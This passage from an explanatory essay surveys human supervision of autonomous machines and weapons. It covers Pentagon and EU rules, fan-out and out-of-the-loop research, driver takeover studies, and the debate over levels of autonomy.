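US policy has started to move from humans in the loop towards humans on the loop. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, drawing on a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished Pentagon targeting doctrine that was revised in April 2026. The doctrine classes current systems as "human in the loop" because a human initiates their actions, and it forecasts future systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them. It also raises the possibility that the speed of war may require completely autonomous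 systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This response is compatible with the doctrine if the official was describing only current systems.

On 5 June a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the department would limit the risks of a rapid update if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

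Congress was also working on the subject. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* compares two drafts of the annual defence bill. The House version requires the Pentagon to update the directive but gives it more discretion than the Senate version, which is more specific. Officials were still revising the directive in late September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian report based on the Washington Post.

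According to the same report, the United States and Russia had several provisions removed from draft international rules at United Nations talks in Geneva that month. One would have required a person to verify targets identified by AI before an attack, which is close to requiring a human in the loop. Another would have required the weapons to work predictably and safely.

The countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons then met in November and gave a group of experts two years to draft international rules and recommend whether to make them binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross had wanted immediate negotiations on a binding agreement. Its proposal would divide autonomous weapons by how predictable they are and what they target, prohibiting unpredictable weapons and those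 that directly target people, and restricting the rest.

### The supervisor in the EU Machinery Regulation

Civilian law describes the person on the loop in more detail. The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027, has rules for autonomous mobile machinery. This category, which probably includes the weeding robot, covers mobile machines with a mode in which the essential safety functions work without an operator's constant involvement.

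The regulation calls the person responsible for watching such a machine its supervisor. Where relevant, the machine must have a supervisory function, which works as follows:

- The supervisor receives information from the machine at a distance.
- The supervisor can start it, stop it or move it to a safe position, but cannot use the function to do the machine's work by remote control.
- These commands work only if the supervisor can see the machine's movements and working area, directly or through a camera, and the protective devices are working.
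- The machine must warn the supervisor of dangerous or unforeseen situations that need intervention.
- The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is inactive.

A farmer who goes indoors could therefore still be the supervisor, as long as a phone shows them the robot and the field properly. They can't switch the phone off and leave the robot running.

The regulation deals with the information that the loop terms leave out, but its warnings depend on the robot's sensors. If the robot misidentifies a sleeping dog as a mound of earth, it will not send a warning, and the supervisor has to notice the dog on the video. The regulation also sets no fixed number of machines per supervisor. A farmer with one robot could watch its video all day, but a contractor with twenty would depend almost entirely on the warnings.

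### How many robots one person can run

Beer and colleagues deliberately limited their framework to one person with one robot, and treated teams of robots as a separate problem. Researchers who study teams use a simple estimate called fan-out, the number of similar robots that one person can run at once. It depends on two times:

- Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention.
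- Interaction time (IT) is how long the person needs to get it ready to work alone again.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use this formula:

Fan-out = NT ÷ IT + 1

Suppose a hospital's delivery robots can each work alone for 12 minutes (the neglect time) and then need 3 minutes of help. After helping the first robot, the operator has 12 minutes to help others before it needs attention again. That is enough for four more, so the fan-out, the number of robots one operator can handle, is 12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5. A teleoperated robot has a neglect time of zero, so the fan-out is 1.

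Engineers can raise the fan-out to 9 either by doubling the neglect time to 24 minutes or by improving the controls so that the interaction time halves to 1.5 minutes. The second change does not make the robots any more autonomous. A company that advertises one operator for nine robots may therefore have more autonomous robots than its competitor, or only better controls.

The calculation assumes that the robots need help one after another, with no gaps or overlaps. If each of the five robots instead needs help at random for 3 minutes in every 15, the chance that at least two need it at any given moment is about 26%. With three robots it is about 10%. These figures don't include the queues that form while the operator is busy, so the real delays would be longer.

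Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time (WT) to the formula:

Fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

If each delivery robot waits an average of 3 minutes for the operator, the estimate falls from 5 to 12 ÷ 6 + 1 = 3. A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another robot, needs time to work out what is happening after switching robots, or has not noticed that it needs help. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of drones, including these delays cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, and loss of situation awareness caused most of the reduction. Even when the drones acted automatically unless the operator objected, the predicted number fell by 36%.

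Fan-out is also an average, so it is a poor guide to emergencies. The weeding contractor might handle all twenty robots on most days because they rarely need help, but that doesn't help if two of them approach a public footpath at the same moment. An employer deciding how many supervisors to hire has to consider how quickly someone must respond and what happens if nobody does.

Neglect time makes sense as a measure only if the robot is meant to be left alone. A robot that keeps care-home residents company, for example, fails at its purpose if people neglect it. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* describes two views of how autonomy relates to interaction. In the first, a more autonomous robot needs less interaction because people can leave it to work. In the second, autonomy makes more frequent and more sophisticated interaction possible.

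### Routine performance and recovery after a failure

Fan-out estimates also assume that the operator can do the job when the robot needs help. Someone who has done nothing for an hour might be slower or less accurate than someone who has been working throughout. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. In their title, "out of the loop" describes an operator who has lost touch with what the system is doing. This can happen even to someone who is legally in the loop, with the power to approve every action.

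Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with different amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies rules to give advice or make decisions. The five conditions ranged from the participants deciding everything to the system acting without them. In the three conditions between, the system made suggestions, acted with their consent, or acted unless they vetoed its choice. Then the system failed, and the participants had to decide by themselves.

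After the failure, people who had been relying on full automation took longer to decide than those who had been working manually. The delay was smaller for people with intermediate levels of control. Answers to the situation awareness questions suggest that the delay arose because participants with automation, though still able to report basic facts, understood less well what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively working out decisions to passively watching the automation make them.

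A later experiment makes it less clear that designers should automate the physical work and leave the decisions to people, as that result might suggest. Endsley and Kaber, whose ten levels separate monitoring, generating, selecting and implementing, had 30 people control a simulated task at different levels and then experience several automation failures.

| Measure | Main result |
|---|---|
| Routine performance | People benefited most when the computer carried out the actions |
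| Recovery after a failure | People did worse if they had not been carrying out the actions |
| Generating options | Human and computer together did worse than either did alone |
| Workload and situation awareness | Workload was lower, and awareness higher, when the computer selected the options |

The first two results show why a designer has to test normal operation and failure separately. Automating the actions helped until the automation failed, then made recovery harder. The third result is a problem for levels at which a person and a robot both produce plans, such as decision support on the ten-level scale of Beer and colleagues. Combining two lists of options takes time, and comparing them may distract the person.

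The last result seems to conflict with Endsley and Kiris's, since automated decisions were associated with better awareness in one experiment and worse understanding in the other. The tasks differed, and people who do not have to choose may have more attention left for the display. It would be unwise to design a control room based on either experiment alone.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined data from 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They ordered the systems by degree of automation, which rises when automation covers a later one of the four stages from acquiring information to implementing actions, or does more within a stage. As the degree of automation rose:

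- routine performance clearly improved
- workload tended to fall while the automation worked, although the pattern was weaker
- performance after a failure got worse
- situation awareness got worse

The losses were most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to helping select an action. For the weeding robot, that is roughly the difference between software that marks plants as unhealthy and software that recommends which ones to spray. With the first, the farmer still has to think about each plant to decide what to do.

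This boundary is close to the one in Directive 3000.09 but falls slightly earlier. Under the directive, a weapon remains semi-autonomous if software recommends a target and an operator selects it. According to the results of Onnasch and colleagues, the operator may already be losing some of the awareness needed to recognise a bad recommendation. Leaving the final selection to a person therefore protects less than it seems to, unless that person has the time and information to judge the recommendation independently.

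The meta-analysis covered very different tasks and summarised results partly by their statistical significance, so it shows the direction of the effects better than their size. It also may not apply to experienced professionals, since a later power-plant study did not find the same trade-off.

If the trade-off holds for a particular job, the best design depends on how often the automation fails and how much harm a missed failure does. The figures below are invented and cover 10,000 decisions, and the automation fails in 10 of them.

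| | Software marks, human decides | Software decides, human monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in routine decisions | 100 | 20 |
| Failures the human misses | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Total mistakes | 102 | 27 |
| Total cost if a missed failure costs as much as 50 routine errors | 200 | 370 |

The automated design makes far fewer mistakes but does worse in the last row. The two designs are equally good if a missed failure is 16 times as bad as a routine error. For lettuces, the automated design is probably better. For a machine that could injure someone, the other design may be better even though its daily results look worse, and testing without any failures would then lead to the wrong choice.

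### Drivers who take back control

Automated cars are the most familiar case of recovery, because a level 3 car requires its user to resume driving on request. A common measure is takeover time, the time from the car's request until the person starts to drive.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 26 people in a motorway simulator and asked them to take control from the automation when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and took longer if they were busy with something else. At 110 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 58 to 785 metres in that time. A car that allows every user 10 seconds would therefore give some people far more time than they need and others too little. The slow drivers may have been able to respond faster, since nothing in the experiment required them to hurry.

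*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, looked for the causes of such differences. Average takeover times were shorter in urgent situations, among people who had already experienced a takeover, and when the request to take over included a sound or vibration. They were longer when people were holding a device or doing something that required them to look away from the road.

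A designer can add a vibrating seat quite easily, but the effect of handheld devices is harder to address in level 3 cars because people buy them largely so they can do something else during the journey. Practice may help drivers take over, although owners of reliable cars get few chances to do it.

A short takeover time also doesn't prove that the person is driving well. In *Transition to Manual*, Merat and colleagues (2014) measured how people steered after automation switched off in a simulator. The drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady the car's position in its lane, and a car at 110 kilometres per hour travels more than a kilometre in that time. A test that stopped measuring when the driver touched the wheel would have missed most of this. In urgent situations, someone can also grab the wheel quickly and turn it the wrong way.

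These experiments may underestimate the problem on real roads. A participant in a simulator knows that researchers are watching and probably expects something to happen within the hour. An owner whose car has worked without trouble for six months has less reason to pay attention. On the other hand, simulator participants are not in danger, and real danger might make people respond faster.

A remote operator has further difficulties. They can't feel the car brake or look around as a person in the driver's seat can, and they may first have to find out which car needs help and where it is. If the video arrives half a second late, a car moving at 50 kilometres per hour is about 7 metres ahead of where it appears on the screen. It therefore makes sense for a remotely supervised car to be able to stop safely before anyone answers.

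### Confusion and blame

Operators can misunderstand a robot even when nothing has failed. Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2007), in *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction*, observed a team over two years as scientists in the United States used a robot to search for life in Chile's Atacama Desert. The robot worked at three levels of autonomy, so the researchers could compare the problems at each.

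When the robot had little autonomy, the scientists mainly lacked information about its surroundings. For example, they might not know enough about what lay outside a photograph it sent. As the robot made more decisions, they more often wondered why it had acted as it did. If it returned without a measurement they had requested, they might not know whether it had met an obstacle, run short of time or decided that another measurement mattered more.

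More autonomy therefore changed the kind of confusion instead of removing it. A wider camera view could help with the first problem but would do little for the second, which requires a record of the robot's reasons. This field study of one project cannot show that autonomy alone caused the difference, because the equipment and the team's experience also changed. It did find problems that a one-hour laboratory experiment would probably miss.

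Explanations can also affect whom people hold responsible. Kim and Hinds tested this in a Lego experiment inspired by observations of a delivery robot in a hospital. They independently varied whether the robot had more or less autonomy and whether it explained its behaviour. When the robot was more autonomous, participants gave it more of the credit and blame, and gave less of both to themselves and other participants. When it explained itself, they blamed other participants less but did not blame the robot less. Explanations reduced blame more when the robot was more autonomous.

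These findings concern whom people blame, which can differ from who is at fault. A nurse may blame an autonomous robot for a late delivery even though a colleague gave it the wrong room number. Kim and Hinds also studied a harmless task, and people might judge themselves differently after an injury.

The difference matters because the law may hold supervisors responsible for a machine they feel they do not control. The Department of Defense requires its personnel to remain responsible for how they use AI, no matter how much of the work the AI does. An operator who approves a target that software suggested could be responsible for the attack while believing that the software made the decision.

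## Whether autonomy fits on one scale

When software finds a target and an operator approves it, the operator does little of the work but makes the final decision on the attack. A single grade for the weapon's autonomy could reflect the operator's small share of the work or their full authority, but not both. Critics of levels also question whether people do less as robots do more, whether the work divides neatly between people and robots, whether levels help designers, and whether a higher level affects people predictably.

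### More autonomy with more human involvement

A scale that runs from full human control to none implies that the human's role shrinks as the robot's grows. Beer, Fisk and Rogers found two schools of thought, one linking greater autonomy with less interaction between robots and people, and the other with more. The two schools may partly be counting different kinds of interaction, since a robot can interact very little with its operator and a great deal with the public. A museum guide robot, for example, might work all day without a supervisor while talking to 200 visitors.

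*A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) examined what researchers mean by "autonomy" by reviewing 500 papers from two conferences and two journals, all with that word or a related one in the title, abstract or keywords. Only 235 stated or implied a definition. Another 238 used the word just as a label, as in "autonomous robot". The remaining 27 either mentioned robot autonomy only when summarising earlier work or were about human autonomy.

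The researchers sorted the definitions into six forms of autonomy. The counts add up to more than 235 because some papers used more than one form.

| Form | What it measures | Example of a high degree | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | How little a human operator is involved while the robot runs | A robot vacuum cleans a room without help | 178 |
| Shared | How far human and robot are both intentionally involved | A person sets the speed and direction of an arm that picks items off a shelf | 49 |
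| Cognitive | How far the robot reasons and decides | A robot weighs up whether to obey an order | 34 |
| Non-deterministic | How much of the behaviour people left open in advance | A robot receives a destination and finds its own path | 18 |
| Physical | How far the robot takes physical action | A drone recharges itself and keeps flying | 4 |
| Intentional | How far the robot works towards a goal that it represents internally | A robot chooses the moves most likely to win a game | 3 |

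These distinctions could explain some contradictory results. One study found that people trusted a robot more when it had more autonomy, and another found that they trusted it less. Kim and colleagues suggest that the first study measured how little people intervened, while the second measured the robot's cognitive abilities. Someone might well trust a robot that needs no help but distrust one that questions orders.

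To show why one scale is not enough, they plot operational autonomy against intentional autonomy on a chart with two axes.

| Robot | Human operator's involvement | Robot's involvement in pursuing a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated robot | High | Low |
| Drone swarm | High | High |
| Robot vacuum | Low | High |
| Robot that wanders at random | Low | Low |

A scale that measured only human involvement would give the drone swarm the same grade as the teleoperated robot, even though the drones do far more on their own. It would also give the vacuum the same grade as the wandering robot, which has no goal.

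Whether a single scale can distinguish a swarm from a teleoperated drone depends on what the scale measures. Suppose one operator makes 100 decisions an hour for a teleoperated drone, which makes none itself, and another makes 100 an hour for a swarm of 50 drones, which together make 900 of their own. If both operators are busy for the whole hour, a measure based on their time gives both systems 0% autonomy. A measure based on the share of decisions made by the machines distinguishes them, giving the drone 0% and the swarm 90%, but it doesn't show that the swarm's operator has no time to spare. The time-based grade also depends on whether we rate the whole swarm or one of its drones, which needs an average of only two human decisions an hour.

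The six forms are not six independent scales either. Shared autonomy combines the operational and intentional forms, and Kim and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to measure the non-deterministic form. For example, the number of "if" statements in a robot's program would be a poor guide to how freely it behaves. In their review, about three-quarters of the papers that defined autonomy used the operational form, so the usual scale measures what most researchers in the field mean by autonomy.

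The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman made a related proposal in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He separates human control from computer automation and argues that a good design can have a high degree of both.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Piano | Digital camera |
| Low human control | Mousetrap | Airbag |

A digital camera sets the focus and exposure and corrects for a shaking hand. The photographer still chooses what to photograph, sees a preview, and can change the settings or delete the result. The photographer does less work than someone using an old manual camera but has at least as much control over the picture.

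This works because control, in Shneiderman's sense, is the ability to determine the result, and people can have that ability without using it much. In the 2014 definition of robot autonomy, "without external control" more naturally means that nobody is steering the robot at the time. A delivery robot that a nurse can redirect at any moment, but rarely does, could therefore have high autonomy and be under high human control.

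Human control and automation compete within a single decision. If the photographer and the camera select different focus points, only one setting can take effect. Human control also takes time, and an airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it. Shneiderman's proposal is therefore a good argument against rating a whole machine on one scale, but it does not rule out Sheridan and Verplank's original scale, which covered one decision at a time.

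### What people and robots need from each other

Johnson and colleagues argue that levels focus on how independent a machine is, although the success of joint work depends on how people and machines rely on each other. Their example is a computer that finds options and selects one when asked, acts once the human approves, and reports if the human wants to know. They rate it level 6 of 10, which sounds semi-autonomous, even though the computer is fully self-sufficient and has no self-directedness. It does all the work on the task but waits for the human at every step.

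Their alternative, coactive design, starts from interdependence. For each step of a task, such as an engineer inspecting a bridge with the help of a drone, the designer lists what the human does, what the computer does and what each needs from the other.

| The engineer | The drone | What the engineer needs from the drone | What the drone needs from the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for options | Lists cracks it could examine | Whether it is ready to fly | The request, and news of any work on the bridge |
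| Asks it to select one | Chooses a crack | The full list and the reasons for the ranking | Preferences, such as checking the supports first |
| Approves the choice | Flies to the crack | Its reasons and how confident it is | Approval, and any areas to avoid |
| Asks for a report | Reports on the inspection | Progress and weather conditions | What to report, when and to whom |

Some of these needs are hard constraints. If the drone needs approval to fly, for example, it can't continue until it gets it. Others are what Johnson and colleagues call soft interdependence, meaning help that improves the work but isn't essential. The drone could finish without warning the engineer that the wind is rising, but the warning might save a wasted trip to the far end of the bridge. Johnson and colleagues suggest that great teams differ from good ones in how well they provide such help, but give no measurements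 to support this.

Designers can use the analysis to see the effects of a change before anyone builds it. Suppose they let the drone select a crack without being asked. Its level of autonomy rises, but the engineer loses a chance to direct it and may never see the other cracks on the list. The designers could keep the automatic selection and add a display of the full list. According to Johnson and colleagues, a designer with only levels to go by must build both versions and compare them.

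Someone who wants to keep levels could reply that coactive design extends function allocation as much as it competes with it, because it also begins by recording who does what, as an allocation profile does, and then adds detail. It is also harder to use for comparisons. A bridge authority choosing among ten drones would have to read ten tables, with no rule for ranking them. There is also little teamwork to analyse when a drone photographs an empty field on its own every night.

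Even so, the objection shows that a design at a higher level can be worse. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a completely capable person with no skill at working with others, who would cope badly in most everyday situations. Likewise, the engineer may get better inspections from a drone that explains its choices than from one that never needs to ask.

### Levels as a plan for development

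In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a Defense Science Board task force of independent advisers reviewed many studies of levels of autonomy funded by the US Department of Defense. It recommended that the department abandon the levels.

The task force complained mainly that military organisations had turned levels into development plans, with each level as a milestone. Developers then concentrated on giving the computer more functions instead of asking what people and machines could achieve together. This produced brittle systems, which worked in expected conditions but needed extra staff when something unusual happened.

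The advisers also objected that one level cannot describe a whole mission. A drone might follow its route by itself while an operator controls its camera, so it would be at two levels at once. Finally, they thought that levels encouraged commanders to fear machines that nobody controlled. In their view, no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is, because people supervise both to some degree.

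In place of levels, the Defense Science Board offered a framework that looks at a design from three points of view:

- **Who uses the autonomy.** A drone's operator, a team leader and a mission commander make different decisions, and software could help each of them.
- **When they use it.** A drone might take off automatically, need close supervision over its target and then fly home by itself.
- **What the whole system gains and loses.** More autonomy can improve one part of a system and cause problems in another.

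The framework lists five trade-offs for the last of these. The examples in the table apply them to a team that uses drones to map a forest fire.

| Trade-off | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Best performance or resilience | The system fails in unexpected conditions | Software tuned for clear air loses its position in smoke |
| Efficiency or thoroughness | The system keeps to a plan that no longer suits the situation | The drones follow the shortest route after the fire has moved |
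| Central or distributed control | Coordination takes too much effort | Three crews spend their time agreeing who covers which valley |
| Local or overall view | People receive too much data and decide slowly | A commander gets video from every drone at once |
| Short-term or long-term goals | Cooperation breaks down | One crew maps its own area quickly and leaves no charged batteries for the next |

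The department's own drones show why these side effects matter. Planners had expected about 20 continuous patrols, but demand grew to 85, day and night. As a result, it was not unusual for 170 people to support one patrol by uncrewed aircraft. A grade for the aircraft's autonomy would not have shown how many people were needed. But the advisers blamed growing demands that exceeded what the system was designed for, so autonomy levels were not the direct cause.

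The same advisers still describe autonomy as a continuum, from human control of every decision to delegation with only high-level supervision. They object to dividing the continuum into a few separate steps and to assigning a vehicle to one step for an entire mission. An engineer could address much of that objection by writing a separate allocation profile for each function and each phase of the mission. Beer and colleagues also accept that one robot can span several levels.

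Airlines have had similar trouble. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, describe several that wrote policies around a strict hierarchy of levels. The airlines changed these policies after gaining experience, because pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in many combinations. A cockpit with only the autopilot on is not at a higher or lower level than one with only the automatic throttle on.

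Jamieson and Skraaning also report a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling. A speaker whose technical group had discussed levels over five or six meetings asked the audience whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. One audience's response is weak evidence, but these people had a practical reason to want a scale that worked.

### The power-plant dispute

Designers might accept an awkward scale if they could use it to predict how people would perform. The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues seemed to show that they could, because higher degrees of automation were associated with better routine performance and worse recovery after failures. Supporters of this finding call it the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

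Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the effect applies to experts in complex jobs. Of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, only four used people other than students. With more automation, routine performance improved in one of those four, got worse in another and showed no clear change in the other two. Their summary reports how well people did the main task after a failure for only one of the four, an experiment with air traffic controllers, and it shows no effect. Four experiments are too few to show that the effect is absent among experts, but they give designers little reason to rely on it.

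They then tested the prediction themselves in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Crews of expert operators worked in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room, using a computer system that helped them follow procedures for testing the plant's pressure relief system. The crews worked manually and with three degrees of automation. During the experiment, a valve in the simulated plant failed to close.

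The operators' performance after the valve failed did not differ significantly between the four conditions, and their measured situation awareness improved as automation increased. Neither finding fits the lumberjack effect, which predicts that operators with more automation will handle a failure worse and know less about what is happening. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

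Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied with five objections:

- The valve failed, but the automation did not. The effect concerns what happens when people lose the help they have come to rely on, or when that help is wrong.
- The situation awareness test asked how important different readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.
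- The operators' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop as automation increased, which fits the predicted effect.
- There were only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test for a trade-off between routine work and failures.

The objection about the valve seems the most serious. A system that helps crews with a fault and keeps working throughout might well improve performance at higher degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 article adds to the doubt, because it lists early results from what appears to be the same experiment and puts the performance result under routine work instead of recovery from a failure. Even they seem to have been able to classify the valve problem either way.

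The reply still does not establish the original claim. Wickens and colleagues agree that the meta-analysis lacked experiments with real operators in realistic settings, and they call the question open. Some evidence supports them. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues gave experts a complex simulation with three realistic levels of automation and confirmed some of the laboratory findings.

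Mica Endsley, whose experiments helped to establish the out-of-the-loop problem, defends levels differently. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), she describes an "automation conundrum" in which, as automation becomes more extensive and reliable, the people overseeing it become less aware of the situation and less able to take over. Her model of how people oversee autonomous systems includes their attention, trust and how actively they are engaged. Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* presents the level of autonomy as one of several design choices, along with which functions to automate and when.

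On this view, a level doesn't have to predict performance by itself. An excellent control room display might keep operators alert at a high level of automation, while a poor one could confuse them at a lower level. This makes Endsley's position more plausible than a rule that higher levels mean worse recovery, but also harder to test, because supporters could attribute an unexpected result to the display, the training or the operators' trust.

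David Kaber, who developed the ten levels of automation with Endsley, wants finer levels. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he accepts that the existing levels predict performance unreliably, but finds them handy and thinks designers should not drop them without a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that an unreliable model can do harm in safety-critical work, whether or not anyone has a better one. Sheridan doubts that either more data or finer levels would be enough. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes him arguing that a science of function allocation may be unachievable and that design will continue to depend mostly on experience and trial and error.

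### The case for keeping levels

The critics mostly discuss the design of complex systems. Levels are easier to defend when people have to describe, buy, regulate or compare machines.

Levels of autonomy give people a shared vocabulary, which saves effort even if it is imprecise. Engineers, nurses and managers who plan a hospital robot may never read a full analysis of its functions, but they can all understand that it will ask for help, so nobody has to watch it. Designers can also combine levels with descriptions of teamwork. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk et al., 2026) uses levels of automation as part of a shared language, alongside team design patterns, which are reusable descriptions of how people and machines work together.

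Levels also help buyers to draw up a shortlist. A hospital that asks for shared control with robot initiative is telling suppliers that a nurse must be free to do other work until the robot calls for help. The hospital can then reject robots that need constant watching before it spends money on tests, though it still has to ask how often a robot calls for help and whether the robot can use the lifts. The Board's framework, with its three views and five trade-offs, is worth the effort for a fleet of military aircraft but may be more than a hospital needs to choose a robotic laundry trolley.

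Regulators need boundaries, because a person either has a legal duty or does not. The boundary between SAE levels 3 and 4, for example, determines whether someone in the driver's seat may sleep. A table of interdependence might describe the journey much better, but it would not show whether that person may sleep. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, first issued a few months after the Board's advice, also sorts weapons into categories.

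A boundary can still be in the wrong place. Jamieson and Skraaning question whether SAE's scheme is a good basis for regulation, partly because it leaves out automatic emergency braking. Leaving it out is reasonable if the levels are meant to state the driver's duties, but it makes them a poor guide to which of two cars is safer. Canellas and Haga (2020) report that Sheridan called the US road safety agency's categories for automated cars a key example of levels that don't suit their context.

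Finally, levels work well for comparing machines that do similar tasks. Pittman argues that people need them to compare what two systems can do. Suppose two robots carry the same linen along the same corridors, and the only difference is that one needs a porter to call the lift. Ranking them doesn't require deciding whether sensing counts for more than planning, because the other robot does everything the first one does and also calls the lift. Researchers need some way to order degrees of automation to study whether more automation in the same job makes people slower to recover.

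Pittman also reports that Bradshaw and colleagues (2013) considered discrete levels meaningless at best and dangerous at worst. "Meaningless" seems too strong for a ranking like that of the two linen robots, but "dangerous" is fair if a manager takes it as proof that the hospital can do without porters.

### Different questions and real disagreements

Several of these methods seem to compete only because their supporters all claim to be describing autonomy. They answer different questions.

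| Question | Method that answers it best |
|---|---|
| Who has the final say in this decision? | Sheridan and Verplank's levels |
| Must the person in the driver's seat watch the road or be ready to take over? | SAE's levels |
| Which parts of the task does the robot do? | An allocation profile |
| How difficult are the mission and the surroundings? | The other two axes of ALFUS |
| What do the person and the robot need from each other? | Coactive design |
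| What might more autonomy do to the rest of an operation? | The Defense Science Board's framework |

A hospital could use all of these methods for one delivery robot without contradicting itself, except SAE's levels, which apply only to road vehicles. The methods measure different things, so the result of one should not be used as the result of another. A car's SAE level, for example, does not measure how difficult its journey is.

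Some disagreements remain after we separate the questions, such as whether experts recover less well from a failure if they had more automation before it. A better experiment could largely settle this. It would test many professional crews with several degrees of automation, and the automation itself would fail without warning. The researchers would measure performance before and after the failure and ask operators about the current state of the plant. Power plants have few crews to spare for such work, which helps explain why the evidence is still thin.

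Another question is whether to refine levels or drop them as a design method. Kaber expects finer levels to produce better predictions, while Jamieson and Skraaning suspect the concept itself is faulty. Experiments on operators alone won't decide this, because designers could misuse an accurate scale or do good work with a crude one. A fairer test would be to give similar design teams the same job, have some use levels and others use coactive design, and compare the systems they build.

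People also disagree about whether independence is the right goal. Johnson and colleagues see it as a stage on the way to people and robots working well together, while the usual scales put it at the top. The better aim depends on the job. A spacecraft that is out of contact for hours has to operate alone, but a robot that helps a patient out of bed should keep responding to the patient, even if it could do the whole lift on its own.
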